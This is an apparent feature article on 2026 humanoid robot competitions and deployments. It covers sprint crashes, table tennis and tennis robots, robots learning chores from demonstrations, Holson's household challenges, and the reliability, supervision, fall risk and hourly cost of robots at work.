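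The paradox is also not a permanent law. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the roboticist Benjie Holson describes devising household challenges when he thought home robots were 15 years away, but robots met those challenges within months.

### Fast robots that couldn't stop

Even at running, the sprinters' skill was narrow. On the first day of the Games, most of the robots in the 100 metres crashed into the padded wall behind the finish, and one caught fire (Randolph, 2026, *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive*). In the final, AP reports, several robots, including the champion, hit the barrier. Sparks flew, staff sprayed fallen robots with extinguishers, and almost all the runners left on stretchers.

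The Japanese edition of People's Daily Online reports that sprinting robots struggle to stop because they lean far forward and would fall forward if they braked hard. It adds that human runners prepare to slow down a second or two before the finish line, but these robots began braking only after their sensors had detected the line.

A robot running at the champion's average speed of 11.6 metres per second would need roughly 19 metres to stop. This estimate assumes that it leans back 20 degrees, which lets it slow down by about 3.6 metres per second every second without tipping over. Reacting 0.3 seconds late would add 3.5 metres.

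The teams also had little reason to make their robots stop safely, because the clock stopped at the line and hitting the wall didn't affect the ranking. The crashes are therefore better evidence of what the race rewarded than of whether humanoids can ever brake. Hannover Messe's *An Ode to the Stability Algorithm* (2026) points out that top speed hardly matters in a factory, but a robot must stop reliably when a person enters its workspace.

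Yicai Global reports that several robots collapsed as soon as the starting pistol fired. Tang Jian, chief technology officer of X-Humanoid, which built the champion, told Yicai that movement becomes extremely difficult to control at very high speeds, particularly on bends. Simulations by Huang and colleagues support this. Their robot recovered from every strong push at 5.5 metres per second, but at 6.5 it recovered from only 56 percent of backward pushes and 72 percent of sideways ones.

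Yicai Global also reports that Tang rated current humanoids at 60 out of 100, though it may have confused him with Zhao Tongyang of EngineAI, who gave the industry the same score. The missing 40 points reflect a lack of sustained, fine control, which a nine-second race barely tests.

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, has long warned that when people see a machine do one thing well, they assume it has the general competence of a person who could do the same. He repeated the warning to Scientific American after the half marathon. A human who wins a half marathon can also find the way to the start and avoid spectators, but Lightning ran a mapped course with a support crew and still crashed into a barricade. Brooks called the race a publicity stunt, which undersells the engineering, but his warning is right. It also applies to housework, since a robot that folds one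 T-shirt may be unable to fold a duvet cover. Inferring general incompetence from one failure is just as unsafe, because a robot that can't pick up beans may still be good at moving boxes.

### What the ball games add

Table tennis and tennis are the best evidence that robots can succeed without following a set path. A player has to see the ball, predict its flight and choose a stroke in a fraction of a second.

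The table tennis event was fully autonomous. Lee (2026) reports in *PKU-BAAI Team Crowned Champions at World Humanoid Robot Games* that a team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence beat the University of Hong Kong's SMASH team 11–0 and 11–7 in the final. The winners didn't get their robot to serve by itself until the eve of the competition.

*SMASH* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the Hong Kong group's system, which uses only the robot's own cameras and estimates the positions of the ball and robot more than 50 times a second. From the ball's predicted flight, it calculates seven numbers that specify where the racket should meet the ball, how fast and in which direction the racket should be moving, and how much time is left. The controller then follows the most suitable stroke from a library based on 400 recordings of people, adjusting it to the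 ball.

The tennis demonstration was more spectacular but is harder to assess. Galbot's press release *World's First Autonomous Humanoid Tennis Match* (2026) claims more than 100 consecutive autonomous rallies at the opening ceremony. The Next Web's *Galbot Robots complete 100 consecutive rallies against a tennis champion* identifies the opponent as Zheng Jie, a former Wimbledon semi-finalist, and takes the claim to mean 100 exchanges in a row. The article calls tennis a far better test than sprinting, but notes that nobody outside the company has verified the count and that Galbot has not published a success rate.

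A robot must return 99.3 percent of balls to have an even chance of returning 100 in a row. Published research is well short of that. The robot in *ATHLETE* (2026) cleared the net with 14 of 30 forehands and 16 of 30 backhands, and its longest rally with a professional lasted eight rounds. The conditions differed, and Zheng may have hit balls that were easy to return, but the gap is large enough that independent figures would be useful.

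An "autonomous" robot may also rely on outside equipment to see. In *ATHLETE*, motion-capture cameras around the court supplied the positions of both ball and robot. But the robot in *Towards Professional Tennis Styles for Humanoid Robots with Adaptive Motion Planning* (2026) could serve without outside equipment, using just a camera and a tracking device.

These performances show that fast perception and reaction are no longer the main obstacle, and that a robot can learn in simulation without a fixed path. But a ball game shares many of the features that make running easy to learn. Every ball has nearly the same size, weight and bounce, and its flight is predictable. A computer can also score the result. Zhang, Lu and colleagues gave their simulated player 200 points for a hit and deducted 200 for a miss. A 3D-printed connector fixed the racket to the *ATHLETE* robot's hand, so the robot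 didn't have to hold it. A robot doing housework must pick up its own tools, keep hold of them and control its force for much longer than the few milliseconds of a tennis stroke.

Mistakes also matter less in a ball game, because each point is a new start. The table tennis champions won 22 of the 29 points in the final, or 76 percent. A household robot that got 76 percent of its steps right and couldn't correct its mistakes would finish a 20-step job about once in 240 attempts.

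## Robots doing the same chores outside the Games

The Games tested only the teams that entered, so a failure in Beijing could be due to the limits of the technology or just to the team that brought the robot. A 2026 contest in Vienna showed how much the team can matter. According to The Robot Report's *AGIBOT holds World Challenge 2026 to see how AI models perform* (2026), 526 teams took part, and the finalists all used G2, the wheeled AgiBot robot that later won the library and firefighting events in Beijing. In the track that tested planning and movement, the champion scored 43.47 points, 31 percent more than the third-placed team's 33.19, apparently because its software was better.

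The best evidence of what robots can do comes from laboratories that specialise in chores, such as Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that develops models for controlling many kinds of robot.

### How a robot learns a chore from people

Most of these laboratories use learning from demonstration, which means training a controller on recordings of people doing the task. The people usually do it by controlling a robot, which is called teleoperation. In one common set-up, a person moves the arms of one robot by hand and an identical robot copies the movements. In another, the person wears a virtual reality headset and holds a controller in each hand. The person repeats an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. Three hundred repetitions of 20 seconds produce 100 minutes of recordings.

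Engineers then use the recordings to train a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Its developers have already trained the network on images and text, so it can recognise a teapot or a sleeve before it is trained on any demonstrations.

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent model from Physical Intelligence with about five billion adjustable numbers. It receives up to four camera views, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "peel vegetables". From these it predicts the next 50 movement commands, which cover one second on most of the company's robots. Training adjusts the network to make the average of

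log π(*a* | *o*, *c*)

as large as possible. Here *a* stands for the recorded movements, *o* for what the robot's cameras and joints registered, *c* for the instruction and π for the probability that the network gives to those movements. In other words, the network learns to consider likely whatever the person did in that situation.

Finally, the robot works alone. It carries out 15 or 25 of the 50 commands, then predicts a new set from fresh images. If a shirt lands in an unexpected position, the robot changes its plan within about half a second. This lets it handle cloth without the repeating cycle that a runner follows.

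Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) explains a weakness of training robots to copy people. If a robot puts its gripper slightly in the wrong place, its situation no longer quite matches the demonstrations, so it is more likely to make a bigger mistake, which takes it even further from them. According to the company, demonstrations alone can easily produce a robot that succeeds half the time, but rarely one that succeeds every time.

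### What practice on the real robot adds

Physical Intelligence addresses such failures by letting the robot practise (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025). The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. Sometimes an operator takes over after a mistake and corrects it, which gives the model an example of how to recover.

A second network learns from all these attempts to predict how many time steps remain until the task is finished. Engineers can then judge any stretch of movement by how much it shortened the job:

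*A* = *R*(before) − *R*(after) − *n*

where *R* is the predicted number of remaining steps and *n* the number that have passed. Suppose that 300 steps remain and the robot works for 50. If the prediction falls to 220, *A* is +30 and the movement was better than expected. If it falls only to 280, *A* is −30. The main model trains on good and bad movements alike, with a label on each, and at work the engineers ask it for good ones.

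This method can find a mistake long before it causes a failure. If a robot picks up the filter holder of an espresso machine at a bad angle, it may not get stuck until it tries to insert the holder. The second network can learn that the earlier grasp made success less likely.

On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot also folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home, working for more than two hours without interruption. It took around two and a half minutes per item, much slower than a person.

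Scoring a half-folded shirt is still a problem with the method. *ALOE* (2026), a study that began with 150 demonstrations of folding, penalised a robot for closing its gripper on nothing, picking up several layers, shaking the garment repeatedly or folding before flattening. It also penalised flattening the garment again partway through, although that can be a sensible way to recover. A person had to reset the task after each attempt, so practice was much slower than in a simulation with thousands of runners.

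### Holson's 15 challenges

Benjie Holson, a roboticist at Robust AI, was disappointed by the first Games in 2025 because people mainly want robots to do chores. That September he published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a list of 15 household tasks in five groups. To win a medal, a team had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a robot doing one of the tasks autonomously. The robot could have wheels and could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken.

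The table lists each task and a team that has reportedly completed it.

| Group | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: none known | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang up a dress shirt: none known |
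| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Unlock a lock with a key: Physical Intelligence |
| Fingertips | Roll up matching socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog poop bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange by hand: Xingdong Era |
| Wet work | Wipe a worktop: Physical Intelligence | Wash peanut butter off the gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

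Holson told Scientific American that he had expected teams to complete some bronze tasks within a month or two and the hardest tasks after a year or 18 months. Physical Intelligence published its results after about three months.

Scientific American credits Physical Intelligence with 11 tasks. The company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) also describes 11, but one of them is peeling an orange, which its robot did with a metal tool. Holson's rules forbade tools for that task, and the company doesn't count it as a success, so the strict total is ten.

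On average, the robots succeeded in 52 percent of attempts and got 72 percent of the way through a task. The company doesn't say how many attempts it made or how long they took. Since a medal required only one good video, a robot with a 52 percent success rate would have an 89 percent chance of earning one within three attempts. The medals show that a robot can do these tasks, but a household wouldn't tolerate one that fails nearly half the time.

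None of these robots was a humanoid with legs. Physical Intelligence used two-jaw grippers on arms that were fixed in place or mounted on a wheeled base. Holson hadn't decided whether to accept fixed arms, which always reach from the same position.

The company blamed its gripper for the two gold tasks it missed. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a dress shirt's sleeve, and it couldn't peel an orange without a tool. A different hand was enough for the orange, at least. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Xingdong Era peeled one without tools in April, 35 percent faster than Physical Intelligence had with a tool. It also beat the earlier times for the key and sock tasks by 25 and 30 percent. Holson accepts a new record only if it is at least 25 percent faster, so all three qualified.

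The dress shirt task has gone unsolved for longer. The shirt starts with one sleeve inside out, and the robot must fix the sleeve, put the shirt on a hanger and fasten a button. Holson originally thought robots would need three to ten years to manage this. Hanging up clothes also had the highest failure rate in Beijing's household event, although the task there was easier and the winning robot completed it. Because the two tests are unrelated, their results suggest that hanging clothes is technically difficult, not just that the Beijing teams were weak at it.

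### Folding in 2026

Ai and colleagues ran the most informative comparison between a robot working alone and one under human control. They used a pair of heavy industrial arms and a model that had learned to fold on a smaller, lighter robot. Although they had no recordings of folding on the industrial arms, the model folded shirts with them in 80 percent of trials.

Ten expert operators then tried the same task. They averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience but had never folded a shirt with these arms, and they got no practice. They succeeded 80.6 percent of the time. With only 30 human trials, the gap is too small to be meaningful, and the humans got slightly further through the task on average, 91 percent against 86.

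If most teams in Beijing's household event did choose teleoperation despite the halving rule, their software was probably well behind the best available, at least for folding. But folding on a soft bed after tidying a living room is harder than the task in the experiment, where the shirts started flat on a table and neither the robot nor the operators had to untangle them.

The experiment also qualifies Fung's point that one robot's skill doesn't transfer directly to another. Operators of the small robot tilted its gripper to press the fabric against the table. On the large arms, the model gripped from straight above, which suited their shape better, although nobody had shown it how. But both robots were pairs of arms with two-jaw grippers, so the experiment provides little evidence about a humanoid that must keep its balance.

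Averages like these can hide where a robot fails. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026) gives the result of each of a robot's 20 attempts to fold trousers, 14 of which succeeded. The robot failed twice at the first fold and four times at the second, and it put the trousers in place every time it completed both folds.

The study also tested π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model. Both models succeeded in trials 1 to 3 and failed in trials 4 to 6, probably because trials with the same number used the same trousers or starting position, and some of these were harder. If so, even 20 trials may cover only a handful of different situations.

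Ilia Larchenko, an independent researcher, beat 61 other teams in the simulated round of the LeHome Challenge and came second in the final with real robots. Larchenko's *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a network that predicts both the next movement and its own chance of success. The robot used the predicted chance of success to detect failures as they happened and to choose between possible movements. Larchenko had little time to test the system's parts separately, so it is unclear which mattered most.

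### Humanoids with legs

There is less evidence about robots that walk while doing chores. *HAF-VLA* (2026) tested a humanoid that had to pick clothes up from a bed, walk to a washing machine, put them in and close the lid. Walking adds a source of error, because if the robot stops five centimetres too far to the left, its hands will be off by the same amount unless its arms correct for it. The study awarded points for each stage completed instead of counting successes, so a robot could have scored well without finishing the chore.

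The broadest test of legged humanoids comes from Figure, a Californian company. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots, running a model called Helix 2.5, completed 56 percent of trials in 30 homes they had never seen. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task.

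Figure also released about four hours of video. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务* (2026) describes a robot that missed the last object on the floor, changed its angle and tried again. Another robot folded four towels almost without error but took more than five minutes, or over 75 seconds per towel.

These are Figure's own results. A robot that fails almost half the time isn't ready to do housework unsupervised, but the results are still impressive because the company collected no data in the homes beforehand. At least some teams in Beijing's household event had practised in a mock-up of the contest.

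### Why the robots at CES looked so much worse

Gizmodo's *Humanoid Robots Are Here… and Embarrassingly Bad at Being Our Servants* describes SwitchBot's Onero H1 at CES, a consumer electronics show in Las Vegas, in January 2026. The robot was supposed to load dishwashers and make coffee, but on the first day it could only spin back and forth. When it worked, it slowly dragged a shirt to a washing machine, opened the door and put the shirt in.

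LG's CLOiD folded towels very slowly and at one point malfunctioned. Staff surrounded it, and one of them blocked a reporter's view. The robot later went back to folding. Another company's 170-pound (77-kilogram) humanoid fell on a journalist.

Gizmodo gives no times or failure counts, and a crowded exhibition hall is a bad place to test a robot because the lighting is unfamiliar and people keep walking through the robot's view. But homes are unpredictable too. Holson warned that even Physical Intelligence's robots might fail with a different table, lighting or sock. The company's own figures support his warning. Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90 percent for tasks in the training data but range from 60 to 80 percent for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

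Published research and trade shows also present different robots. A laboratory can choose its best model and its best day, while an exhibitor has to show a planned product for several days. The failures at CES are good evidence about those products, but not about what the best robots of the time could do.

### Can a camera replace the sense of touch?

Rodney Brooks, who works with Holson at Robust AI, doubts that this progress will lead to human-like dexterity. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he criticises Figure and Tesla for trying to teach humanoids manual skills from videos of people. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match human manual skill within decades.

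Brooks writes that machine learning succeeded at speech recognition and image labelling because engineers already knew how to capture sound and pictures in a form that preserved what people need to understand them. He argues that no comparable technology exists for touch that can record, store and play back everything a hand feels while it ties a knot. A video of the hand leaves out most of the information that guided it.

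A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks also cites a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and needed about four times as long.

The demonstration supports a weaker claim than Brooks makes. The woman did light the match, so feeling in her fingertips made her faster and surer but wasn't essential. She could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, which most robots can't do nearly as well. But she had just lost a sense she had relied on all her life, and a robot that learns without touch from the start might find ways to compensate.

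Holson shared some of Brooks's doubts at first. His challenge post listed the lack of touch and force feedback among the main limits of current robots, and Brooks quoted the list to support his own case. Three months later, Physical Intelligence's robots were turning keys and spreading peanut butter without force sensors. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do.

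The explanation he heard is that a wrist camera lets the robot infer forces from how things bend. Its rubber fingertips deform when it grips an object, and when it spreads peanut butter, the knife bends and the bread gives way.

Some simple physics shows where this works. A soft fingertip behaves roughly like a spring, so the force is

*F* = *kx*

where *k* is the stiffness and *x* the distance by which the rubber is compressed. Suppose the stiffness is 1 newton per millimetre and the camera can detect a change of 0.1 millimetres. The robot can then distinguish forces that differ by 0.1 newtons, which is plenty for a sandwich.

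Holding the nail in the earlier example took 20 newtons per finger. That would compress the rubber by 20 millimetres, far more than the thickness of a typical fingertip pad. Rubber ten times as stiff would compress by only 2 millimetres, but the smallest force the camera could detect would rise to 1 newton. A job that demands both delicacy and force is therefore difficult, because delicate work suits a soft fingertip and forceful work suits a stiff one. The camera must also see the point of contact, which would be hidden if the hand were inside a sleeve.

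The evidence so far counts against Brooks's claim that visual data can't possibly be enough, at least for tasks such as using a key, but not against his broader prediction about human-like dexterity. The robots failed nearly half the time at Holson's tasks. Figure's trials involved towels, bedding and household clutter, and folding towels was one of Holson's original examples of a job that needs neither strong wrists nor a sense of touch. A fairer test would include jobs like driving nails, which robots struggled to do in Beijing even with people controlling them.

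Researchers could settle much of the dispute by training two copies of the same robot on the same tasks, one with touch sensors and one without. Brooks points to a promising way to collect the data. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attached a robot hand to a glove, so that the robot's fingers copy the wearer's from about ten centimetres away. The robot hand records what it touches, and the wearer feels some of the force on the robot's joints.

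### How much data does a chore need?

Holson's other doubt is about how much data robots need to become more adaptable. He told Scientific American that each step towards generality seems to take ten times as much. Physical Intelligence needed less than nine hours of recordings for most of his tasks. If working with any sock took one such step, and working in any room took another, nine hours would become 90 and then 900. At eight hours a day, recording 900 hours for a single chore would take nearly four months.

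Laboratories collect much more data for cloth than for simple objects. In *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot picked up fruit without failing after 0.26 hours of demonstrations. For folding clothes, the researchers used 6.5 hours, 25 times as much. Even then, they tested the robot only on items from its training, in new arrangements. *DeMaVLA* (2026) used 21.9 hours for shirts, 8.4 for skirts, 3.7 for trousers and 3 for towels. These figures are the amounts the researchers chose to record, not the minimum needed.

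The argument against Holson's rule is that robots can use data from one task to learn another. Physical Intelligence repeated his challenges with a model that had learned from images and text but not from other robot tasks. Given the same kind of training for each chore, this model never succeeded and got only 9 percent of the way through on average. A few extra hours were enough for the company's usual model because it had already learned from a large collection of other robot tasks.

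Figure's results support the same conclusion. Its Helix 2.5 model completed 56 percent of the household trials after learning from a large collection of human behaviour, but only 9 percent without it. According to 智东西, the company kept the task recordings, model design, training method and evaluation the same, so the difference very probably came from the human data. The model also needed only half as many task recordings as its predecessor. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports that Figure plans to spend a billion dollars within a year paying people to film themselves doing chores.

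Shared data lowers the cost of adding a chore, but someone still has to pay to collect that data. Holson may be right about the total cost even if he overstates the cost of each additional chore. His factor of ten is an impression, and none of these experiments measured it directly.

The kind of data matters as well as the amount. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, the model became much worse at short tasks it hadn't seen before. Removing a random fifth did far less damage. Another hour of folding the same shirt probably helps less than an hour spent on something new.

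Recordings of poor work can also help if people label them. Ai and colleagues sorted their laundry demonstrations by speed and quality, then trained models on the best 30 percent, 50 percent, 80 percent or all of them. Adding worse demonstrations could make a model worse if they were unlabeled, but the model kept improving when they were labeled for speed, quality and mistakes.

The data a robot records during regular use in its workplace may be especially valuable for training. Weave, a company whose robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, contributed its recordings to the general training of a Physical Intelligence model. Physical Intelligence (2026) reports that this reduced repeated missed grasps by 42 percent and halved the number of times a person had to step in per load.

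## How to judge whether a humanoid is ready for paid work

For a laundromat, halving the interruptions per load may matter more than folding a harder garment, because every interruption takes an employee away from other work. Contests and laboratory tests seldom measure interruptions over a whole shift, and they rarely include the cost of the robot's work. An employer needs to know both, as well as whether the robot worked alone, whether the place and objects were new to it, how often it failed, how its speed compares with a person's, whether it recovers from mistakes and what happens when it falls.

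### Who was in control, and what was new?

In *A skeptic's guide to evaluating viral humanoid robot videos*, Hsu quotes the advice of Dipam Patel, a doctoral candidate at Purdue University. Patel advises viewers to assume that a person is controlling the robot remotely unless the company or research paper explicitly states otherwise.

Some products combine autonomy with remote human help. Salvador reports that 1X's home robot NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and that owners can book a remote expert for unfamiliar or complicated chores. This may work well, but the household is then partly hiring a person, who may also be able to see inside the home.

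The next check is whether the robot had practised in the same room with the same objects. Zhou Xinghao, whose company collects training data for robots, says in The World of Chinese's *Exit Stage Left* (2026) that a single reliable action can take up to 60 hours of recordings. Even then, he says, rotating a cup can confuse the robot. At a FamilyMart shop in Beijing, Galbot's G1, the model that won the household event, could fetch drinks from a fridge and sausages from a warming oven but struggled with a bag of crisps.

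A robot that can only handle familiar things may still be worth using in a factory, where engineers can map the floor beforehand and make sure every basket is the same. A home robot has to handle new objects because its owners will keep buying them.

### How many attempts, and how many failures?

A perfect record over a few attempts proves little. If a robot fails a fraction *p* of the time, its chance of succeeding *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that a perfect record still leaves plausible:

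*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large

A humanoid that succeeds 20 times without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 14 percent. Bringing that upper limit down to 1 percent takes about 300 successes in a row. A single perfect run, such as one in a contest final, is compatible with almost any failure rate.

The count must include every attempt, since a company that reports 300 successes may have made 500 attempts and published only the good ones. The acceptable failure rate depends on the job. A robot that drops one parcel in 100 may be good enough for a warehouse, but at that rate a home robot handling 20 plates a day would drop about six a month.

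### Speed, help and recovery

A fair comparison of speed covers a whole shift, including charging and stoppages. Robot Era (Xingdong Era), the company whose robot peeled an orange, has put hundreds of robots to work sorting parcels in China. *The World of Chinese* puts their efficiency at 90 percent of a human sorter's, and *Intl robot games eye industrial adoption* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) puts it at around 85 percent at some sites. Both figures appear to come from the company.

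A robot that works around the clock at 85 percent of human speed does as much in a day as a person does in more than two and a half eight-hour shifts. Its slower speed is therefore no reason to reject it, unless it holds up faster workers further along the line.

Help from people is often more expensive than slowness. As an illustration, take a robot that needs two minutes of help in every ten. If each robot needs *h* minutes of help in every *T* minutes, one person can look after at most

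*N* = *T* / *h*

robots, which is five in this case. The five robots also stand idle while they wait for help to finish, so together they do only as much as four uninterrupted ones.

Even five robots per attendant is optimistic, because it assumes that the attendant takes no breaks and that no two robots need help at once. If problems occur at random, at least two of the five will need help at the same time about 26 percent of the time, and at least one will have to wait. With three robots, this happens about 10 percent of the time.

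AgiBot supplied more than 300 humanoids and robot dogs to entertain and guide visitors at a theme park in Zhuhai from September 2026. Yicai's *给机器人算“绩效”* (2026) reports that each robot needed its own employee at first, that one employee later managed three, and that AgiBot was aiming for ten by the end of the year. At ten robots per employee, each robot could take up at most six minutes of the employee's time per hour, including charging and repairs. AgiBot's president, Peng Zhihui, told reporters that robots will never pay for themselves if every one comes with a "nanny".

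Few interventions are a good sign only if the robot detects its own mistakes. A robot that doesn't detect that its hand is empty may carry on without asking for help, and someone will discover the missing goods only later. To test recovery, a buyer could move an object while the robot is reaching for it. A good robot will look again and retry, then stop and call someone if that fails. One successful retry per step can make a mediocre robot dependable, as the arithmetic of long tasks showed.

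### What happens when it falls?

Chris Atkeson, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Glickman that humanoids can be dangerous without human supervision because they are heavy and could hurt someone if they freeze and fall over. He has long worked on lighter, softer robots that could care for people without harming them. Aya Durbin of Boston Dynamics acknowledged that using humanoids in places such as homes could be risky until there are rules and standards. Her company makes a humanoid, so she has no commercial reason to exaggerate the danger. She wants engineers to design humanoids to go to the ground as safely and controllably as possible when they break down.

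A rough calculation supports them. Figure's latest humanoid, Figure 03, is about 1.7 metres tall and weighs 60 kilograms. If a robot of that size toppled like a stiff pole, its head would reach the floor at

*v* = √(3*gL*) = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres per second

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *L* the robot's height. That is about 25 kilometres per hour. The fall would release some 500 joules, as much as a 25-kilogram sack of cement dropped from two metres. Halving the robot's weight would halve this energy. Padding would also help, because the force of a blow falls as the stopping distance grows.

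Cutting the power usually stops a wheeled robot or a fixed arm where it is, but Benjie Holson, who devised the household challenges, pointed out to Scientific American that a humanoid that loses power falls down. Staying upright can also be dangerous, since a robot that starts to tip must throw a leg forward very fast. Holson prefers what he calls centaur robots, with arms and a head on a wheeled base. He thinks the makers of legged humanoids hope to make them so valuable that society tolerates the risk, as it does with cars.

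Humanoids pose hazards besides falling. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) records robots that lost control, hit barriers, broke at the waist or thrashed during preparations for the Games and the World Robot Conference. The entry mentions property damage but no injuries. At the theme park, AgiBot's staff hadn't expected children to hug the robots.

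A factory robot can pass this check by working behind a barrier, but a home robot would need to be able to lose power beside a toddler without hurting the child.

### What does an hour of its work cost?

According to Glickman, a basic model from Unitree, one of the cheapest on the market, costs just under $5,000, while some advanced humanoids cost more than $100,000. 1X charges $20,000 for NEO, or $499 a month. In *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, Sellers (2026) cites an average price of about $29,600 for robots shipped in the first half of 2026.

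The price alone reveals little about the cost of the work. A fairer figure is the cost of getting as much done as a person does in an hour:

*C* = (*c* + *w* / *N*) / *s*

Here *c* is the robot's cost per working hour, *w* the attendant's hourly wage, *N* the number of robots per attendant, and *s* the robot's output as a fraction of a person's.

Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, has published unusually detailed prices for the next version of Digit, its legged humanoid. According to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026), a customer will be able to buy one for about $200,000 or rent it for $8,500 a month. With set-up, software and maintenance, a robot would cost about $400,000 over five years if bought and $535,000 if rented.

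| Working time over five years | Bought | Rented |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours a day, 250 days a year | $40 an hour | $53.50 an hour |
| 16 hours a day, 250 days a year | $20 an hour | $26.75 an hour |
| Without a break | $9.13 an hour | $12.21 an hour |

If a purchased Digit works 16 hours a day at human speed and never needs help, *C* is $20. If it needs help for two minutes in every ten from an attendant who earns $20 an hour and looks after five robots, its output falls to 80 percent and *C* rises to $30.

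Supervision makes up a larger share of the hourly cost when the robot is cheap. Over 10,000 working hours, a $5,000 humanoid costs 50 cents an hour before repairs and electricity. If someone earning $20 an hour has to watch it full-time, the total is $20.50 an hour, which is more than it would cost to have that person do the job.

### Three robots at work

Figure livestreamed its humanoids sorting parcels in May 2026. Digit carries baskets of metal parts at a South Carolina factory owned by the German car-parts maker Schaeffler. The Shenzhen company X Square offered help in the home through the Chinese services platform 58.com. The table's sources are heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* for Figure, *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* and Sellers for Digit, and The World of Chinese for X Square.

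| Check | Figure's livestream | Digit at Schaeffler | X Square's home service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous? | Yes, according to Figure | Apparently | Unclear |
| New place or objects? | Same conveyor belt throughout | Mapped site, same task | Customers' homes |
| Failures | Some dropped or misplaced parcels, no count | About 2% of 25,000 loads | Unknown |
| Speed | 2.9 seconds per parcel | About a minute per trip | Unknown |
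| Human help | Unknown | Unknown | An engineer and a cleaner came too |
| Recovery | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Protection from falls | Unknown | Plexiglass barrier | Unknown |
| Cost | Unknown | $10 to $25 an hour, according to Agility | 149 yuan (about $22) for three hours |

Figure extended a planned eight-hour shift to 200 hours. Its robots had to find the barcode on each parcel and turn the parcel so the code faced down. They handled 249,560 parcels without a hardware failure. In an earlier ten-hour contest at the same task, a robot was almost as fast as an intern, averaging 2.83 seconds per parcel to the intern's 2.79.

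The livestream is good evidence of endurance and speed, but three robots took turns because each battery lasts about four hours. On average, each robot worked 67 of the 200 hours, which would raise the cost of filling the position.

Accuracy is harder to judge. A critic in Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* saw parcels with the barcode facing the wrong way and saw a robot knock one off the belt. If the robots mishandled only one parcel in 1,000, they would have made 250 mistakes. The critic added that the robots did just one small part of the sorting work in a real logistics centre.

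Digit's job is the best-documented paid work by a humanoid as of late 2026. The robot carries 25-pound (11-kilogram) baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor belt in two four-hour shifts, with a break to recharge. The person who used to do this is now a supervisor. Because Digit can't yet detect people nearby, it works behind a barrier.

Agility reports an "operational accuracy" of roughly 98 percent at Schaeffler but has not clearly defined the term in public. If each round trip takes two minutes, Digit makes 240 trips in an eight-hour day. If 98 percent accuracy means that two loads in 100 go wrong, about five of those trips fail. That seems tolerable if the robot stops and waits, but less so if it spills metal parts on the floor.

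The cost claim is weaker. Agility estimates that Digit costs $10 to $25 an hour, compared with $20 for an entry-level worker at the factory. At the prices for the next version, a purchased robot would have to work nearly 22 hours every day for five years to cost $10 an hour, or almost nine hours every day to cost $25. The upper end of the range is therefore plausible, although Agility may have based its estimate on different terms.

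The Robot Report lists Toyota's Canadian plants and the online retailer Mercado Libre among Digit's other users. It reports that Digit robots have operated for a total of more than 65,000 hours across nine sites, or about 32 years of full-time work for one person. Digit has also moved more than 100,000 containers for the logistics company GXO, a total that Sellers calls small for a large distribution centre.

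X Square's service failed the supervision check because it needed two people for one robot, which some Chinese social media users joked about. The fee was about 50 yuan an hour, or 25 yuan for each person if none went towards the robot. X Square was presumably subsidising the service to gain publicity and experience. Without a record of who did what, nobody can tell how much of the cleaning the robot did. Still, the service took a robot into ordinary homes, a much harder setting than a conveyor belt.

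AgiBot has proposed a single number for comparing such deployments, called Worken (AGIBOT, 2026). According to Yicai, it is the number of active robots multiplied by their autonomous working hours and by their output relative to a person's. The theme-park fleet scored 33,480, or about 112 human-equivalent hours per robot if 300 robots contributed.

This formula is more useful than counting robots sold, but it leaves out the staff who look after the robots. At one employee for three robots, a fleet of 300 needs 100 people. A better version would subtract the hours they spend on this work. It is also hard to see how AgiBot would measure a dancing robot's output against a person's.

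### Can medals become orders?

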